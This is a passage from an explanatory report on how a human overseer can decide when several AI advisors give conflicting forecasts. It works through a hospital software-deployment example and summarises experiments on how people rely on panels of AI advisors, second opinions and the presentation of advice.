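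*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines an AI agent's safe set as the situations from which it can still avoid failure. Outside that set, no option is safe, including stopping. If the hospital stops halfway through moving its bookings, for example, it may be unable to run either system. Before the move begins, it has to consider whether it could stop safely partway through.

### What to do while undecided

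#### Run a trial

Like the earlier trial on one ward, a trial has value here only if it could change the decision. Take the hospital that has a two-thirds belief in a 3 percent failure rate and a one-third belief in 30 percent, and so keeps the old software. If it learned that the rate was 3 percent, it would deploy, with an expected value of +6.7. If it learned that the rate was 30 percent, it would keep the old software. Knowing which is right is therefore worth up to

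2/3 × 6.7 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 4.5.

Most trials give imperfect answers. Suppose this one identifies the correct rate 80 percent of the time, whichever rate is true. A favourable result would lower the estimate to 0.06 and make deployment worth +3.4. The chance of a favourable result is 60 percent, so the trial is worth about 2.0. If the trial were right only 60 percent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result would leave the estimate at 0.098, above the break-even point. The trial has value only if it is right more than about 63 percent of the time.

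I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an overseer with a single probability. This result can fail for an overseer with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White in which somebody takes a claim you know nothing about and writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up, but paint hides which side is heads.

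The coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your probability of heads was 0.5 before you looked, and now it spans the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Philosophers call this widening of the set of probabilities dilation.

Dilation can make someone who follows the worst-case rule willing to pay to avoid information. For example, a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails is worth +2.5 before they look. After they look, its worst case is −10 whichever side they see, so they would refuse it. An overseer who uses a set should therefore work out beforehand how each possible result of a trial would change the set.

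#### Take a step that can be undone

The hospital could run the old and new systems together, so that staff can return to the old one within hours. Suppose this limits the loss from a failure to 20. Deploying then has an expected value of +1 even on C's forecast of 0.30, so it is worthwhile on all three forecasts as long as running both systems costs less than 1.

This makes the disagreement irrelevant without showing which advisor is right. It works only while the hospital can go back. Before each further step, such as deleting the old database, somebody should test that the hospital can still do so.

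#### Wait for evidence

Delay makes sense if useful evidence is on its way. Suppose C predicts a 30 percent failure rate, the alternative view is 3 percent, and the hospital can say only that the probability of C's view being right is between 10 and 90 percent. The hospital then has a range of failure probabilities, and both ends of the range fall as other hospitals deploy the software without a serious failure. The upper end is 0.099 after ten clean launches and 0.084 after eleven. Since 0.084 is below the break-even point, the hospital can then deploy without choosing a single starting probability.

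If the hospital had allowed any probability from 0 to 100 percent, no number of clean launches would have helped. Someone who starts certain of C's view stays certain, so that extreme would remain in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. An overseer who wants to learn from experience has to exclude certainty at the start.

Waiting also costs money. If the hospital loses 1 in savings for each month of delay, a trial worth 4.5 has a net benefit of only 1.5 if it takes three months, and is not worth running if it takes five. The hospital should set a date for the decision and say in advance what it will do if the evidence is still unclear by then.

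#### Refer the decision to someone else

Referring the decision to someone else helps if that person has information the overseer lacks, or the authority to accept the risk. A software engineer who has moved a similar database might know whether C's comparison is apt. A senior manager who receives the same three forecasts and no other evidence is no better able than the overseer to tell which is right.

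A reviewer who receives too many false alarms may stop reading them carefully. If any one of ten advisors can trigger a referral, and each wrongly warns about 5 percent of harmless proposals, the reviewer would receive about 400 of every 1,000 harmless proposals. Requiring two warnings would reduce that to about 86. The overseer could still refer a proposal after a single warning when the possible harm is severe, and ask that advisor to name the fact the reviewer should check first.

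## How do people decide when several AI advisors disagree?

A manager who reads three conflicting forecasts may follow the majority, pick a favourite or stick with a first impression, whereas a pooling rule gives the same result whoever applies it. Researchers have begun to study what people do, mostly with yes-or-no judgements rather than forecasts of an action's consequences.

### Panels of one, three and five

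Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran an experiment with 348 people. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and then answered again. Every AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

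Of these participants, 260 saw a plain panel of one, three or five AIs. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6 percent with one AI and 73.7 percent with three (p = 0.012). On the dating task, median accuracy was 64 percent with one and 68 percent with three (p = 0.002). Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and participants with five AIs did not do significantly better than those with one on any task. Somebody who always copied a single AI on the dating task would have scored 70 percent, slightly better than the median participant with three AIs.

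Tsuchiya and Baba think larger panels failed to help because people found a three-to-two split confusing. Another possible reason is that all the AIs were trained on the same 500 cases, so the fourth and fifth may have added little information. The other 88 participants saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice.

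### Unanimous panels and lone dissenters

When a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a five-AI panel, their chance of switching depended heavily on how much the AIs agreed with each other.

| Panel of five | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one AI disagreed with the others, participants were significantly less likely to change their answers on two of the three tasks. Such dissent can protect people from a mistaken majority but also keep them from following a correct one. On the income task with three AIs, participants who started with the right answer gave it up 79 percent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 40 percent of the time when one AI agreed with them. Participants who started with the wrong answer corrected it 90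 percent of the time when all three AIs were right, and 46 percent of the time when one was wrong. Overall, participants who initially disagreed with the panel ended up right slightly more often when it was unanimous (57 percent) than when one AI dissented (51 percent).

People also became more confident when the AIs agreed and less confident when they disagreed. On the income task, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice from three AIs and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after divided advice.

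These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of agreement, because the AIs tended to agree on easier cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in a study of 240 participants, who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. One AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the rest saw all three. The researchers chose cases so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed.

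| Separate assessments | Participants' response | Saw combined verdict only | Saw all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagree | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more often when they could see that the separate assessments agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong. Seeing disagreement made almost no difference. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the cases of agreement, but it would have lowered accuracy if the AI had usually been wrong. Across all cases, showing the separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

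Agreement that develops gradually can also be persuasive. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss factual claims and value questions, such as policy preferences, with three AI agents. In one group, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one agent disagreed and two supported the participant. In the third, two agents supported the participant at first but changed sides during the discussion.

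On factual claims, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all the agents disagreed with the participant from the start. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the group where agents changed sides. But participants who saw agents change sides finished 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who faced a constant lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when there is no new information. Effects on value questions were smaller and less consistent.

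People may not always treat agreement among AI advisors as evidence. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants discussed social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research on such topics in which people did not see agreement among agents as a sign of reliability. They note that those questions had no correct answer.

### Second opinions

An overseer might rely on one main advisor and consult another as a check. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The main AI was right on 15 of 20 reviews.

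In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's judgement. When that judgement usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the approximate net effect on accuracy was

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 points,

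and the experiment found no significant change. If both effects stayed the same size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only when the main AI was right less than two-thirds of the time.

In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no significant difference to how they used it. However, the opinions had all come from people, so the result does not show how participants would handle disagreements between real AI models.

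In the third experiment, the 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it, and only about a third ever did. The 31 who requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI accepted 47 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61 percent for similar people without the option. They did not reject significantly more right answers. This is promising, but the group was small and self-selected, and its overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

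Disagreement reduced trust in the main AI in these experiments but had no effect in the study of used cars, possibly because the car buyers also saw a combined verdict, which may have seemed to settle the conflict.

An opposing view may be more useful when it comes with reasons. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of 20. Some participants also saw a second model's opposing prediction and the words in the review that supported it. They accepted fewer of the first model's errors than people who saw only the first model's case, and fewer than people who saw evidence for both sides from the first model alone. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so this is evidence of less misplaced trust rather than better decisions.

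### Older findings about human advice

Psychologists have long studied how people combine advice with their initial opinions. Ilan Yaniv and others found that people tend to give advice too little weight. Lu and colleagues note that people discount advice especially heavily when it is far from their own view.

Suppose the hospital's manager starts with an estimate of 0.03, and the three advisors' estimates average 0.12. If the manager gives their own estimate 70 percent of the weight, the result is 0.057 and the hospital deploys the software. If the manager weights all four estimates equally, the result is 0.0975 and the hospital keeps the old software.

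People often choose one opinion when averaging would do better, as Jack Soll and Richard Larrick have studied. Suppose two advisors predict 40 and 100 missed appointments and the true number is 60. Their errors are 20 and 40, so picking one at random gives an average error of 30. The average prediction, 70, is off by 10. If both predictions were too high or both too low, averaging would have the same expected error as a random pick. Choosing one advisor is better only if the person is good enough at telling which advisor is more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people's selections rarely beat a simple average.

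Experiments with AI show similar resistance to advice. Participants in the used-car study were right 62 to 67 percent of the time, depending on what they saw, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted the combined verdict. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had made a wrong initial diagnosis switched to an AI's correct one only 10 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86 percent of the time.

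Less experienced doctors can have the opposite problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on breast-imaging cases. Their recommendations were right 84.0 percent of the time when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3 percent when it conflicted with it. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (90.7 against 89.3 percent), so the overall averages imply that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77 to 45 percent. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. An overseer choosing between conflicting AIs may have the same difficulty.

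### What to show the overseer, and when

The evidence for different ways of presenting advice is uneven.

| Way of presenting advice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Individual forecasts as well as a pooled one | A partial test by Mishra and colleagues, using one model |
| Individual forecasts only when they conflict | A proposal from Mishra and colleagues |
| A second opinion on request | A test by Lu and colleagues, with a small group of users |
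| Labels for shared sources | A proposal from Lee and Lee |
| The overseer's own judgement first | A test with one AI |
| Feedback on whether past advice was right | Tests with one AI assistant at a time |

#### Individual or pooled forecasts

Some researchers show only the pooled result. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors saw a diagnosis based on the average of five models, without the separate predictions or any measure of confidence, so they could not tell whether the models had agreed. The study did not compare this display with one that showed all five predictions.

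A pooled forecast of 0.12 would hide C's warning about the new database from the hospital's manager. But if the forecasts had been 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, showing all three might mainly make the manager more confident. Showing individual forecasts only when they conflict, which for the hospital means they fall on both sides of the break-even probability, could help with both problems. However, a manager who knows this rule could infer agreement whenever the individual forecasts are missing, and might become more confident anyway.

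#### Shared sources

Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and marking when they reuse the same evidence. Such labels may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people had instructions to disregard support that was not independent, but still counted linked sources that agreed as if each had reached its view separately.

The hospital could instead merge dependent forecasts before the manager sees them. If A and B are the same model and relied on the same audit, the screen would show one forecast of 0.028 for both and 0.30 for C. The experiments described here did not test merging, but with it the manager would not have to correct for the duplication.

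#### Feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to an assistant's reliability only when they learned the right answers. The hospital's manager will get little such feedback, because no one finds out how a rejected launch would have gone. The manager could instead practise on past launches by reading the advisors' forecasts, making a decision and then learning the outcome.

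#### Recording a judgement first

Every participant in the study by Tsuchiya and Baba gave an answer before seeing any advice, so the study cannot show whether answering first helps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and one AI system. One group assessed each written case before seeing the AI's analysis, and the other saw the AI's analysis first. The system then set out where the clinician's assessment and its own agreed and disagreed.

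Clinicians scored 82 percent when they went first and 85 percent when the AI did, compared with 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87 percent, so its influence may often have helped.

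This trial does not show that recording a judgement first improves decisions. Recording one is still useful for the hospital, because comparing the manager's estimates before and after the advice would show whether the manager habitually ignores the advisors or defers to them.

However, the advisors' files should not include the manager's estimate. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI went first. If A, B and C could see that the manager expected a risk of 0.03, their forecasts might move towards it, and the manager could mistake this agreement for confirmation.
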